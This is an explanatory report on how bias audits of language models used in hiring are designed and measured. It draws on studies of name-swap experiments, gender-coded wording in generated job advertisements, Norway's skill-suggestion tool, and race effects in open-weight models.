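# Auditing language models for demographic bias across multiple axes over time

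## What a bias audit of a language model measures

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. An employer can use one to draft a job advertisement, summarise a CV or score an applicant, and in any of these tasks the model may treat people differently by gender, ethnicity, age, disability or some other trait. A bias audit is a planned test for such differences. The auditor runs the model on a chosen task, compares its outputs between demographic groups, and judges any difference against a stated standard.

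People use the term "bias audit" loosely. DCWP, the New York City department that enforces the city's law on hiring software, defines it in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that must include at least certain selection ratios. Researchers apply the term to almost any systematic test of a model's outputs. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues observed in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that regulators often leave its meaning vague too.

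A bias audit can be broken down into five parts: the system, the task, the axes, the comparison and the standard of judgement. In Gaebler and colleagues' own audit, the system was eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The task was to read an application for a teaching post in a Texas school district and rate the applicant from 1 to 5. An axis is a demographic trait along which an auditor compares groups, and this audit had two, race and gender. The comparison was between the same application under different names. The standard was that two otherwise identical applicants should receive similar decisions.

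Researchers often don't state the standard by which they judge a model biased. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems and found that 32 per cent had no apparent ethical concern behind them. Researchers used the term "racial bias" both for a program that placed African-American names closer to unpleasant words and for a filter that scored tweets in African-American English as more offensive, although these faults hurt different people in different ways. Calling an output biased implies that it harms someone. If an audit report doesn't specify who is harmed and how, readers have to guess what a good result would be.

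### Two kinds of harm

Representational harm comes from the way a system portrays a group. A model causes this harm when it writes a job advertisement that describes the ideal receptionist as a cheerful young woman. Allocational harm occurs when a group gets less of something, such as interviews, jobs or money. An example is a model that shortlists fewer older applicants than equally qualified younger ones.

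Representational and allocational harms can be connected, since men who read the receptionist advertisement may not apply. Sources disagree about how closely. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as often "upstream" of allocational ones, and also as damaging in their own right. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. An audit of wording alone cannot support that stronger claim, because it doesn't measure who applied or who got the job. Researchers have often assumed the link without testing it. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

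### Two designs

In a correspondence experiment, the auditor submits cases that are identical except for a signal of a demographic trait, such as a name. Social scientists have used the method to test human employers and landlords for at least fifty years. Gaebler and colleagues adapted it for language models by making eight versions of each of 801 real applications, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They used names strongly typical of each group, changed pronouns and titles to match, and removed details that might contradict the new identity. As a check, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time.

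The models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. The qualifications were the same in every version, so differences between applicants cannot explain the gaps. In the published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggested that the cause may lie in the later stages of training, where developers try to correct bias. They did not test this hypothesis.

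A name-swap test can miss bias that comes from other parts of an application. If an employer's software deleted names and pronouns before the model read anything, the test would show no difference, but the remaining text would still carry clues to race and gender. When Gaebler and colleagues redacted the obvious clues, a simple statistical classifier could still predict both quite accurately from what remained.

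In the other basic design, the prompt mentions no demographic group. The auditor asks for, say, an advertisement for a warehouse manager and examines many generated texts for skew, such as which pronouns appear, which traits the text praises, and whether it uses phrases like "young and dynamic" that readers associate with a group even though they don't name one. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives a similar example from image search, where a query for "doctor" returned more pictures of men than of women. A correspondence experiment compares two versions with each other, but with open-ended text the auditor must decide what an unskewed result would be. Equal shares, the actual make-up of the profession and the wording of human-written advertisements can give three different answers.

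Under either design, the result depends on the task as much as on the model. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, had 11 models set the priority of emergency calls that differed only in a demographic cue. The cue affected the priority when the severity of the incident was unclear, but this effect largely disappeared when the severity was clear. Results also depend on wording. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, gave eight models 200 stereotype statements in five equivalent phrasings, and the answer changed across phrasings in 17.1 per cent of model-statement pairs. Some of that variation is random, since answers changed in 6.3 per cent of cases when the same prompt was run three times, compared with 10.5 per cent across three phrasings.

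The format of the question can even prevent an audit from measuring bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When they showed a model the same application under four names and asked for a ranking with ties allowed, the model declared a tie every time. It also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only after spreading the names across applications of varying quality. In those rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 of a place, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic difference they measured.

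### Putting a number on a difference

For ratings and other scores, auditors commonly report an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For two groups of equal size, as *Meaningful Associations Redux* sets it out, the formula is:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ √((s_A² + s_B²) / 2)

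where s_A and s_B are the two groups' standard deviations. If a model gives applications under women's names an average of 3.9 and the same applications under men's names an average of 3.7, and the standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups, then d = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The gap is a quarter of a standard deviation.

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* rightly calls these values arbitrary, because a small d can have large consequences.

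For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The *Rules of the City of New York* includes a worked example for a tool that screens CVs. The table gives some figures from that example, in which the White and Native American groups include only non-Hispanic applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
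|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.000 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.979 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.000 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.849 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The ratio for women is 555/1,181 divided by 667/1,390, or 0.979.

A widely used pass mark is 0.8. The regulations of the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, have included a "four-fifths rule" since 1978, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the same passage, the agency warns against reading much into small numbers. For example, in the last row of the table, one more selection among the 17 women would have raised their ratio from 0.789 to 0.90.

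The rule has lost official backing in the United States. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. An auditor can still use 0.8 but now has to justify choosing it.

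The two measures can give different impressions of the same scores. Suppose d is 0.25, as above, and scores follow a bell curve in both groups. If the employer sets a cut-off that half of the lower-scoring group passes, about 60 per cent of the other group passes, and the impact ratio is 0.84. If only a tenth of the lower-scoring group passes, about 15 per cent of the other group does, and the ratio is 0.66. The same "small" effect therefore meets the four-fifths rule in a lenient screening round but falls well short of it in a strict one. Gaebler and colleagues also found that the result depended on the cut-off when they used unaltered applications. When they counted only a rating of 5 as a selection, the model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over White ones; when they counted 4 and above, the pattern reversed. Those ratios also mixed the model's behaviour with real differences between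 the applicants, so the researchers then ran the correspondence experiment.

If an auditor calls a difference significant when chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time, then on average one in every twenty comparisons where no real difference exists will give a false alarm. Multiple-testing corrections require stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. The common Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences the auditor reports.

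Vohra and Ravikiran corrected 36 planned comparisons together by this method, and none remained statistically significant. In hiring, applications under Black-sounding names had scored 0.047 rating points higher (d of about 0.04), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.092, which would have counted as significant if tested alone. The null result does not rule out small differences. When the researchers planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test their method, they recovered one of 0.5 standard deviations almost exactly but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

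### How the groups multiply

An intersection is a group defined by two or more axes at once, such as older women. Single-axis results can hide differences between intersections. For example, given four groups of equal size, a model might shortlist 60 per cent of younger women, 40 per cent of older women, 40 per cent of younger men and 60 per cent of older men. The overall rate would be 50 per cent for women, men, younger applicants and older applicants. Both single-axis impact ratios would therefore be 1.0, but the ratio for older women would be 0.67.

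Auditing intersections of demographic axes is difficult because there are so many groups. An audit with 3 genders, 5 ethnic groups, 3 age bands and 2 disability statuses has 13 groups if it takes the axes one at a time, but 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 90 intersections. If 9,000 outputs are spread evenly, each gender gets 3,000 and each intersection gets 100, so the margin of error on an average is about five and a half times as wide for an intersection as for a gender. Comparing every intersection with one reference group takes 89 tests, which at the 5 per cent significance level would produce four or five false positives on average in a system with no bias.

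Most audits avoid the problem by covering fewer groups or axes. An audit can go "beyond binary gender" in two ways, and it can do either without the other. It can include more gender categories, so that non-binary people appear in the results. Gaebler and colleagues used only female and male, as does New York City's example. It can also cover more axes. The EEOC's guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability. An audit that covers only gender can miss larger effects. In the emergency-call audit, Guey and colleagues found larger effects for religious appearance than for gender or race.

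Extra axes also need different signals. A first name can suggest gender and ethnicity, but it is at best a weak signal of age and no signal of disability, so the auditor has to add a graduation year or state the trait outright. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that results from names may not carry over to traits that a text states openly.

### Why one audit may not last

Most businesses that use a commercial language model don't have a copy of it. Their software sends text to the provider's service with an identifier that names the model, and the provider controls what runs under that name. It can change how it serves the model, assign the name to a different model, or retire it. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models, including "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125", and listed their identifiers as current on 1 April 2024. None of the eight is among the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested in 2026.

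The two audits cannot show that models became fairer between them, because the applications, names and instructions changed along with the models. The earlier audit found moderate differences, and the later one found none that remained after correction. To attribute a change in results to the system, an auditor has to keep the test the same.

A repeated audit runs the same planned test again after a year or after a known change of model. New York City's law, for example, lets employers rely on an audit of a hiring tool for only a year. Continuous monitoring samples outputs all the time or reruns a fixed set of test inputs every few days, and a shift of a preset size triggers an investigation. If a provider replaces a model the month after a yearly audit, the next audit is eleven months away, but monitoring could detect the change within days or weeks. When monitoring uses data from real applicants,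 though, a falling impact ratio may reflect a change in who applied rather than in the model. Fixed test inputs avoid this problem but cover only the cases the auditor thought to include.

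## Job advertisements written by GPT-3 and by Norway's employment service

Two audits of job advertisements used different standards to judge whether the text was skewed. Researchers testing GPT-3 counted words that psychologists associate with men, while Norway's employment service compared a tool's suggestions with an official description of each job. Both approaches rest on the assumption that wording influences who applies, and tests of that assumption have given mixed results.

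### GPT-3's advertisements for 15 jobs

In *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) audited GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Their results don't apply to current models, but auditors still use the same kind of word counts. The title comes from a generated advertisement that began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed".

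The researchers considered only jobs with at least 40,000 workers in the UK and at least 1,000 advertisements on a popular British job site. To measure GPT-3's gender associations for these jobs, they gave it prompts such as "What gender is the plumber? The plumber is a" and counted the male and female completions over 1,000 runs per job. They then selected the five jobs most associated with men (plumber, carpenter, electrician, engineer and software developer), the five most associated with women (nurse, housekeeper, occupational therapist, secretary and social worker) and five near the middle (artist, tester, administrator, project manager and writer). At the extremes, practically all the gendered completions were male for plumbers and female for nurses.

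For each job, GPT-3 wrote 40 advertisements from each of nine neutral prompts, such as "Write a job ad for a nurse", for a total of 5,400. The researchers left the model's settings at their defaults, as a non-technical employer probably would. For comparison, they collected 1,275 real advertisements, 85 per job, in January 2022.

### Scoring an advertisement by its words

Gender-coded words suggest a gender without naming it. *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011) provides a widely used list of 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries, compiled from earlier inventories of traits that people associate with men and women. Many entries are stems, so "compet-" covers both "competitive" and "competition". The University of Oregon has published a guide to an online tool that counts these words.

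Here is how the count works for an invented two-sentence advertisement:

> We are a competitive company looking for a confident analyst to lead our sales team. You will support clients and take responsibility for their accounts.

Of the advertisement's 25 words, four are on the masculine list (competitive, confident, analyst, lead) and two are on the feminine list (support, responsibility), making it 16 per cent masculine and 8 per cent feminine. Coded words are much rarer in real advertisements. In a sample of 493 from Canadian job sites, Gaucher and colleagues found averages of 0.83 per cent masculine and 0.63 per cent feminine.

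The method is crude. It counts "analyst" as gendered even though it is the job title here, and "responsibility" even though the word is standard in advertisements for almost any work. The score also depends on the advertisement's length. Adding 25 neutral words about pay, hours and location would lower the masculine share to 8 per cent without changing the description of the ideal candidate.

Borchers and colleagues didn't want to rely on one list, so they calculated six measures, each as a share of the words in the advertisement.

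| Measure | What it counts | In the final score? |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine words | Gaucher and colleagues' masculine list, such as "adventurous" | Yes |
| Feminine words | Gaucher and colleagues' feminine list, such as "affectionate" | No |
| Superlatives | Words of high praise, which earlier research on recommendation letters linked to male candidates | Yes |
| Gender-laden words | Words from a list of 2,311 that researchers had scored for their association with gender | Yes |
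| Power and agency | Verbs that present their subject as powerful or active, such as "dominates" | No |
| Emotional tone | Words that score above 0.75 out of 1 for pleasantness, intensity or dominance | Yes |

They then used principal component analysis to find measures that rise and fall together. The first component is the weighted combination of measures along which the texts differ most, and the second is the combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If masculine words and superlatives tend to appear in the same advertisements, for instance, one component can represent both.

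In the real advertisements, the first component explained 28 per cent of the variation and the second 18 per cent. These are modest figures, since six unrelated measures on a common scale would give about 17 per cent each. Still, several measures that the researchers linked to male bias pointed in a similar direction, and they averaged four of them into a composite score:

bias score = (masculine words + superlatives + gender-laden words + emotional-tone words) ÷ (4 × total words)

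Suppose that besides its four masculine words, the 25-word advertisement has one superlative, two gender-laden words and three emotional-tone words. Its score is (4 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (4 × 25) = 0.10. The same word can be counted in more than one list.

The researchers left out feminine words because they found their role in the analysis hard to interpret, so the score doesn't measure the balance between masculine and feminine words. An employer who added feminine words to offset the masculine ones would lower the score only by making the text longer. The emotional-tone list also includes any very pleasant word, so enthusiasm alone can raise a score.

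The measures related to each other differently in GPT-3's advertisements than in the real ones, so the composite may not measure quite the same thing in both. This makes comparisons between real and generated text less reliable than comparisons between two sets of generated text.

### What lowered the score

With neutral prompts, GPT-3's advertisements had a mean score of 0.059, which means that each of the four lists matched about 6 per cent of the words on average. Borchers and colleagues reported the other results as changes from this baseline.

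| Advertisements | Number | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, neutral prompts | 5,400 | Baseline |
| Real advertisements | 1,275 | −15.4% |
| GPT-3, diversity prompts | 5,397 | −1.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 1,163 real advertisements | 600 | −17.1% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 127 low-scoring advertisements | 600 | −41.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 125 high-scoring advertisements | 596 | +9.0% |

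The diversity prompts, which either requested an unbiased advertisement or described the employer as committed to diversity, made almost no difference on average. The paper's text calls the result marginally worse than the baseline, but its table shows a small decrease. Prompts requesting an advertisement without gender bias had a mean score of 0.063, higher than any of the nine neutral prompts. The lowest score, 0.046, came from a prompt that began "We are focused on hiring minority groups". One advertisement written from that prompt told artists of colour to apply, which indicates who is wanted far more directly than any coded word.

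Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, had a much larger effect than prompting. The computing for all the experiments cost $362.84. The researchers trained the most successful version on the 10 per cent of real advertisements with the lowest bias scores for each job. At least two of three human raters took each of the 30 advertisements sampled from this model for a real one.

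The 41.8 per cent reduction may overstate the fall in bias, because Borchers and colleagues used the same score to select the training examples and to judge the result. GPT-3 learned to imitate low-scoring advertisements, but a different measure of bias might show a smaller improvement or none. Borchers and colleagues called for a check against independent measures.

Length may also account for part of the change. The fine-tuned models wrote 260 words on average, compared with 82 from the neutral prompts, and they included more about salary, duties and required experience. Such details dilute coded words, as the extra 25 words did in the example above. The real advertisements and the model trained on all of them differed from the baseline by 15 to 17 per cent, and dilution could explain much of that difference. It is less likely to explain the gap between the models trained on low-scoring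 and high-scoring examples, unless those two wrote at very different lengths.

Borchers and colleagues considered only binary gender because GPT-3 never gave a non-binary answer when they asked it about a worker's gender. They called the absence of such answers a problematic bias in itself. They also noted that auditors may struggle to find ready-made word lists for non-binary gender or for the other traits that British equality law protects. That obstacle is real, but the absence of non-binary answers is a weak reason to leave non-binary people out. An auditor could still check, for example, how often advertisements refer to the successful candidate as "he or she".

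The researchers said that audits beyond binary gender were urgently needed, and some of the text they generated supports this. One fine-tuned model's advertisement for an engineer included the requirement "Willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values". A gender score doesn't detect a religious requirement, or a sentence that invites artists of colour to apply.

### Advertisements from newer models

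In 2022, Borchers and colleagues thought employers were unlikely to widely use generated advertisements in the near future. MIT's business school, Sloan, has since described an experiment that gave some employers an AI assistant for drafting job posts. The assistant made posting more efficient, but job seekers lost time to low-quality posts.

*Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student project by Yanni at the University of Vienna, applied Gaucher and colleagues' list to 836 advertisements that GPT-4 had written in the role of a recruiter. By this measure, 78.5 per cent of them were male-coded, compared with 15.1 per cent of 839 advertisements written by people.

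The size of this gap is doubtful. Labels such as "male-coded" can turn small differences into large ones. If a simple majority of coded words decides the label, an advertisement with two masculine words and one feminine word gets the same label as one with ten masculine words and no feminine ones. The common masculine terms in the GPT-4 set included "analytical" and "decisions", which may simply describe the work. Yanni also removed the heading "Responsibilities:", which counts as feminine, but mentions doing so only for the generated advertisements. If the human-written ones kept it, removing it would have widened the gap.

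Results from Develop Diverse, a company that sells software for checking job advertisements, are only suggestive, because the company used its own inclusivity score. It rated 1,439 advertisements and found that those written by GPT-4 were 29.3 per cent "more biased" than those written by people. The figure had been 40 per cent in its earlier study, but it fell mostly because the average score for human-written advertisements dropped from 65 to 58 out of 100. GPT-4's average rose only from 39 to 41. Using a fixed set of reference texts would have avoided this problem.

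The company's results also cover age, disability and neurodiversity, but these may not be separate measurements. The scores for "abled", "neurotypical" and "younger" are identical to two decimal places, both for GPT-4 and for human writers.

Two studies tested newer models on related tasks. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The job titles and industries didn't differ significantly by gender, but GPT-5 tended to describe women as empathetic and men as strategic or analytical. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) applied word lists like Gaucher and colleagues' to German CVs written by language models and found no broad difference between men's and women's. The tasks and languages differ too much for either result to settle what these models would write in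 a job advertisement. The GPT-5 result suggests checking adjectives as well as job titles, though it comes from only 24 profiles.

### Norway's skill suggestions

The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, known as Nav, runs a free website where employers advertise jobs. One of its services, Superrask søknad ("super quick application"), lets people apply without a CV or cover letter. The employer lists the skills and traits it wants, and applicants say which they have. Employers don't always list these clearly, so Nav added a language model that reads the draft advertisement and suggests five skills or traits. The employer can use all, some or none of them.

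A word like "competitive" may only set the tone of an ordinary advertisement, but this service also compares applicants with the job on each suggestion that is accepted. Skewed suggestions could therefore affect who gets an interview, even if they are short and no reader notices the wording.

In *Assessing discrimination risk from generated content in the wild*, Bore, Prabhu and Sjødin (2025) examined this tool from inside Nav. They began by asking what kinds of harm it could cause.

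| Type of harm | Example | Their assessment for this tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | "Hair salon seeks female co-worker" | The tool's instructions forbid suggestions about age, gender or ethnic background |
| Denigrating statement | A claim that women are unfit for the fire service | Unlikely, because the tool suggests short phrases about skills and traits |
| Non-inclusive wording | "a young and dynamic start-up" | Small risk, though suggestions could include gender-coded words such as "competitive" |
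| Skewed representation | The tool favours some traits over others across many similar advertisements | The most relevant risk, because it is likely and hard to detect |

Skewed representation can't be detected from a single advertisement. Suppose the tool suggests "leadership" for 30 per cent of drafts in male-dominated jobs and 15 per cent in female-dominated jobs of the same seniority. Each employer sees five sensible suggestions and has no reason to object. An auditor would need a large sample to detect the difference. With 20 drafts of each kind, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, which is wider than the 15-point difference. With 1,000 of each, it would be under 4 points.

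Bore and colleagues considered two standards for judging whether a set of suggestions is skewed. Under historical parity, new suggestions should match the pattern of earlier ones, or depart from it only towards a desired norm such as more gender-neutral language. Under normative parity, suggestions should match what the profession requires.

A tool could pass a historical test by reproducing old advertisements perfectly, stereotypes included. A normative test avoids this problem only if its reference is free of stereotypes. Nav had no historical data from the service, so the researchers used a normative reference, the job descriptions on Utdanning.no, a national careers website that covers more than 600 professions. They considered it suitable because it is public and quality-assured, but its descriptions could still reflect ideas about who usually does each job.

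They couldn't compare the two sets of traits word for word, since "empathy" and "compassion" may express the same requirement. Instead they used text embeddings. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

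Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the following example uses two. If "empathy" were (4, 3) and "compassion" were (3, 4), their similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If "driver's licence" were (4, −3), its similarity to "empathy" would be (16 − 9) ÷ 25 = 0.28.

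For each profession, the researchers matched every trait on the careers website to the tool's closest suggestion and averaged these matches. The website's traits for an electrician are flexible, technical interest, technical insight, physically fit, good communication skills and responsible. In one published example, the tool suggested technical interest, flexible, physically fit, driver's licence and ability to multitask. Three of the website's six traits have an exact match here, technical insight has a near match, and the other two have no obvious counterpart.

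Across many drafts, the tool covered the website's traits best for kindergarten assistants and less well for electricians and some other professions. Most professions were fairly close to the average. A poor match isn't necessarily a fault because, as Bore and colleagues point out, an employer may not bother to ask an electrician for technical interest.

This method measures how much of a list the tool covers, not how skewed its suggestions are. It keeps each distinct suggestion once, however often the tool made it, so a trait suggested for one nursing job in a hundred would count as fully covered, just like a trait suggested every time. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which is serious because the harm that concerned them most is a difference in frequency. The method also starts from the website's traits, so it wouldn't detect if the tool added "competitive" to every advertisement.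 To catch such additions, the researchers proposed a separate comparison with a list of gendered words.

The data had limits too. Nav doesn't save the drafts that employers submit, so the researchers had GPT-4 write substitutes of up to 20 words. They also simulated the service itself by giving GPT-4 the service's instructions. The substitutes were very similar to each other, and real drafts probably vary more.

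Some of the substitute drafts already contained coded wording, such as "Medical center seeks dedicated and compassionate nurse for immediate hire". If the tool then suggested caring traits for nurses, an auditor couldn't tell whether the skew came from the tool or from the invented draft. Drafts that give only the job title and hours would separate the two sources.

Bore and colleagues planned to compare male-dominated with female-dominated professions, using every profession on the website, but had not yet done so. Without that comparison, the case offers a partly tested method but no finding about gender bias.

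The researchers also doubted that Nav could determine from the law how much skew is acceptable. Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act prohibits direct discrimination, but a suggestion such as "kind and caring" for a childcare worker is relevant to the job and excludes nobody. A consistent skew might count as indirect discrimination if it put a protected group at a disadvantage, but a complainant would struggle to identify a specific disadvantage that the law recognises. The Act also obliges public authorities to work actively against discrimination and stereotyping. Bore and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume this duty covers the design of the tool. They suggested that agencies could be required to show that a digital service meets equality standards before launching it, which would shift some of the burden of proof away from citizens.

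### Does the wording change who applies?

Gaucher and colleagues found that masculine-coded words were more common in advertisements for male-dominated jobs. In their Canadian sample, these words made up 0.97 per cent of the text, compared with 0.70 per cent for female-dominated jobs (d = 0.40). A second sample, of 3,640 advertisements for student placements, showed a smaller difference (d = 0.24). The frequency of feminine-coded words didn't differ significantly in either sample.

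They then tested readers' reactions by writing two versions of the same advertisement. A hospital was "determined to deliver superior medical treatment" in the masculine version and "committed to provide top quality health care" in the feminine one. In one experiment, 118 female students each read one version of an advertisement for an estate agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the job's appeal at 3.86 on average in the masculine version and 4.34 in the feminine one, a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. The wording affected how much they expected to belong there, which accounted for part of the difference in appeal, but not how capable they felt of doing the job.

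These experiments can't show that women stop applying, since the students only rated how appealing a job seemed. The test advertisements also contained far more coded words than real ones, about 7 to 8 per cent of the text compared with about 1 per cent. Gaucher and colleagues replied that weak signals may add up because job seekers read dozens of advertisements, but they didn't test this.

However, a later study by Castilla and Rho, *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023), found that gendered wording had negligible effects on job seekers. The study combined a field experiment with records from real postings in the United States, which according to the recruitment publication ERE covered 487,000 job seekers and 296,000 postings. In the experiment, according to Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does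 Little* (2023), 2,500 job seekers each saw a feminine, masculine or neutral description of the same job. The wording had no statistically significant connection with whether women applied.

This is better evidence about hiring than students' ratings are, because it concerns actual job seekers' interest in applying. It may not apply to every generated advertisement, though. If a model uses coded words much more densely than human writers do, its text could be closer to Gaucher and colleagues' test material than to ordinary postings.

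Hu, Denier and colleagues (2024), in *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender and racial segregation*, looked for effects across a whole labour market. They scored 28.6 million UK advertisements from 2018 to 2023 on six kinds of language, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the scores with the share of women in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. The six kinds included trait words like those on Gaucher and colleagues' list and language about family responsibilities, such as parental leave and flexible hours.

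The results for trait words were contrary to expectations. Each step towards feminine wording lowered women's share of the workforce by an estimated 0.26 percentage points, while each step towards family-friendly language raised it by 0.31 points. Language about equality and diversity had no detectable effect on the share of racial minority workers.

These estimates are less certain than the size of the dataset makes them look. Wording can affect who works in an occupation, but the existing workforce can also affect the wording. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues used advertisement length as an instrumental variable, meaning a factor that should affect who works in an occupation only through the wording. Length is a questionable choice, because large employers or senior posts may have both longer advertisements and a different mix of workers.

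The researchers also used advertisement length as the instrument in separate analyses of all six kinds of language. Whether a kind of language appears to raise or lower women's share therefore depends largely on whether longer advertisements contain more or less of it. The statistical evidence is also weak. Hu and colleagues report eight effects on workforce composition, and the lowest p-value is 0.026. None would remain significant at the 5 per cent level after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all eight. The outcome also covers everyone already employed, so it shows who holds these jobs rather than who applied.

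A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. For *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) worked with a Latin American job board for the technology sector. In 2020 the board randomly assigned each of 2,535 Spanish-language advertisements to either its usual editing or gender-neutral editing. Spanish job titles normally take the masculine form, so an editor making an advertisement gender-neutral would change "ingeniero" (engineer) to "ingeniera/o".

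Over the whole sample, the edit changed women's share of applicants by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to +1.3. It had an effect only when few of the similar advertisements posted around the same time used the neutral form. In those cases, women's share rose by 3.7 points, from a base of 14.6 per cent. Del Carpio and Fujiwara's explanation is that women read the neutral form as a sign of a welcoming employer, but that it no longer tells them anything about an employer once every employer uses it.

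Their experiment tested grammatical gender, so it doesn't directly test words like "competitive". If the same explanation applies to coded wording, it limits what an employer can gain by correcting a language model's style. If the model wrote for thousands of employers, the corrected style would become ordinary and applicants would learn little from it.

An auditor who wants to show that wording keeps people from getting jobs therefore needs data on applicants, ideally from employers who assign different versions of an advertisement at random. It would also make sense to record whether generated advertisements mention flexible hours or parental leave, since applicants can use this information and it would not be captured by counting masculine words.

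*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that judged how well a job suited a candidate, and found that masculine-coded wording put women at a disadvantage. An employer's choice of words could therefore affect which candidates a matching service puts forward, even if the candidates themselves ignore the wording.

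## Race, age, disability and non-binary gender in recruitment and targeted text

Gender and race are the easiest traits to audit because names can signal them, but employers discriminate on other grounds too. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of correspondence experiments, which found that human employers discriminate against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. To test a language model for age or disability bias, an auditor needs to signal the trait in some other way, and the choice of signal can change the result.

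### Race

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested for racial as well as gender bias in six open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. All six are far smaller than the models behind the main commercial services.

The researchers prepared 20 pairs of job advertisements. The two advertisements in each pair had the same job title, but one used inclusive phrases such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome" and the other used what they call coded exclusion, such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". Each model played a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt included the candidate's race and a statement that no other background was available. Each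 average in the table comes from 120 ratings, because six models each rated 20 advertisements.

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | Coded exclusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Under inclusive wording, White candidates scored 1.10 to 1.29 points lower than the other groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this "prosocial overcorrection". The gap remained after they adjusted for some models' generally higher scores, and it was widest in Gemma 3, at up to 2.03 points.

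The paper also concludes that coded exclusion penalises non-White candidates. Their ratings did fall more when the wording became exclusionary, but from a higher level, and White candidates still had the lowest average rating under both wordings. The exception was Mistral, which rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones when the advertisement used exclusionary wording.

The models received only the candidate's race and the advertisement. If an advertisement welcomes people from underrepresented backgrounds, a stronger recommendation for a Black candidate may simply reflect the advertisement's wording. The researchers acknowledge that such thin profiles probably exaggerate the effects, so these gaps are a poor guide to results with full CVs.

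In a second task, the models played the job seekers. When told they were Black, the models rated their interest at 8.48 for inclusive advertisements and 6.88 for exclusionary ones, a drop of 1.60. The drop was 0.68 for White personas and 0.73 when the prompt gave no race. Compared with giving no race, the Black label increased the drop by 0.87, because interest was 0.30 higher for the inclusive advertisements and 0.57 lower for the exclusionary ones. Adding gender to the personas made little difference, at most 0.16 points within any racial group.

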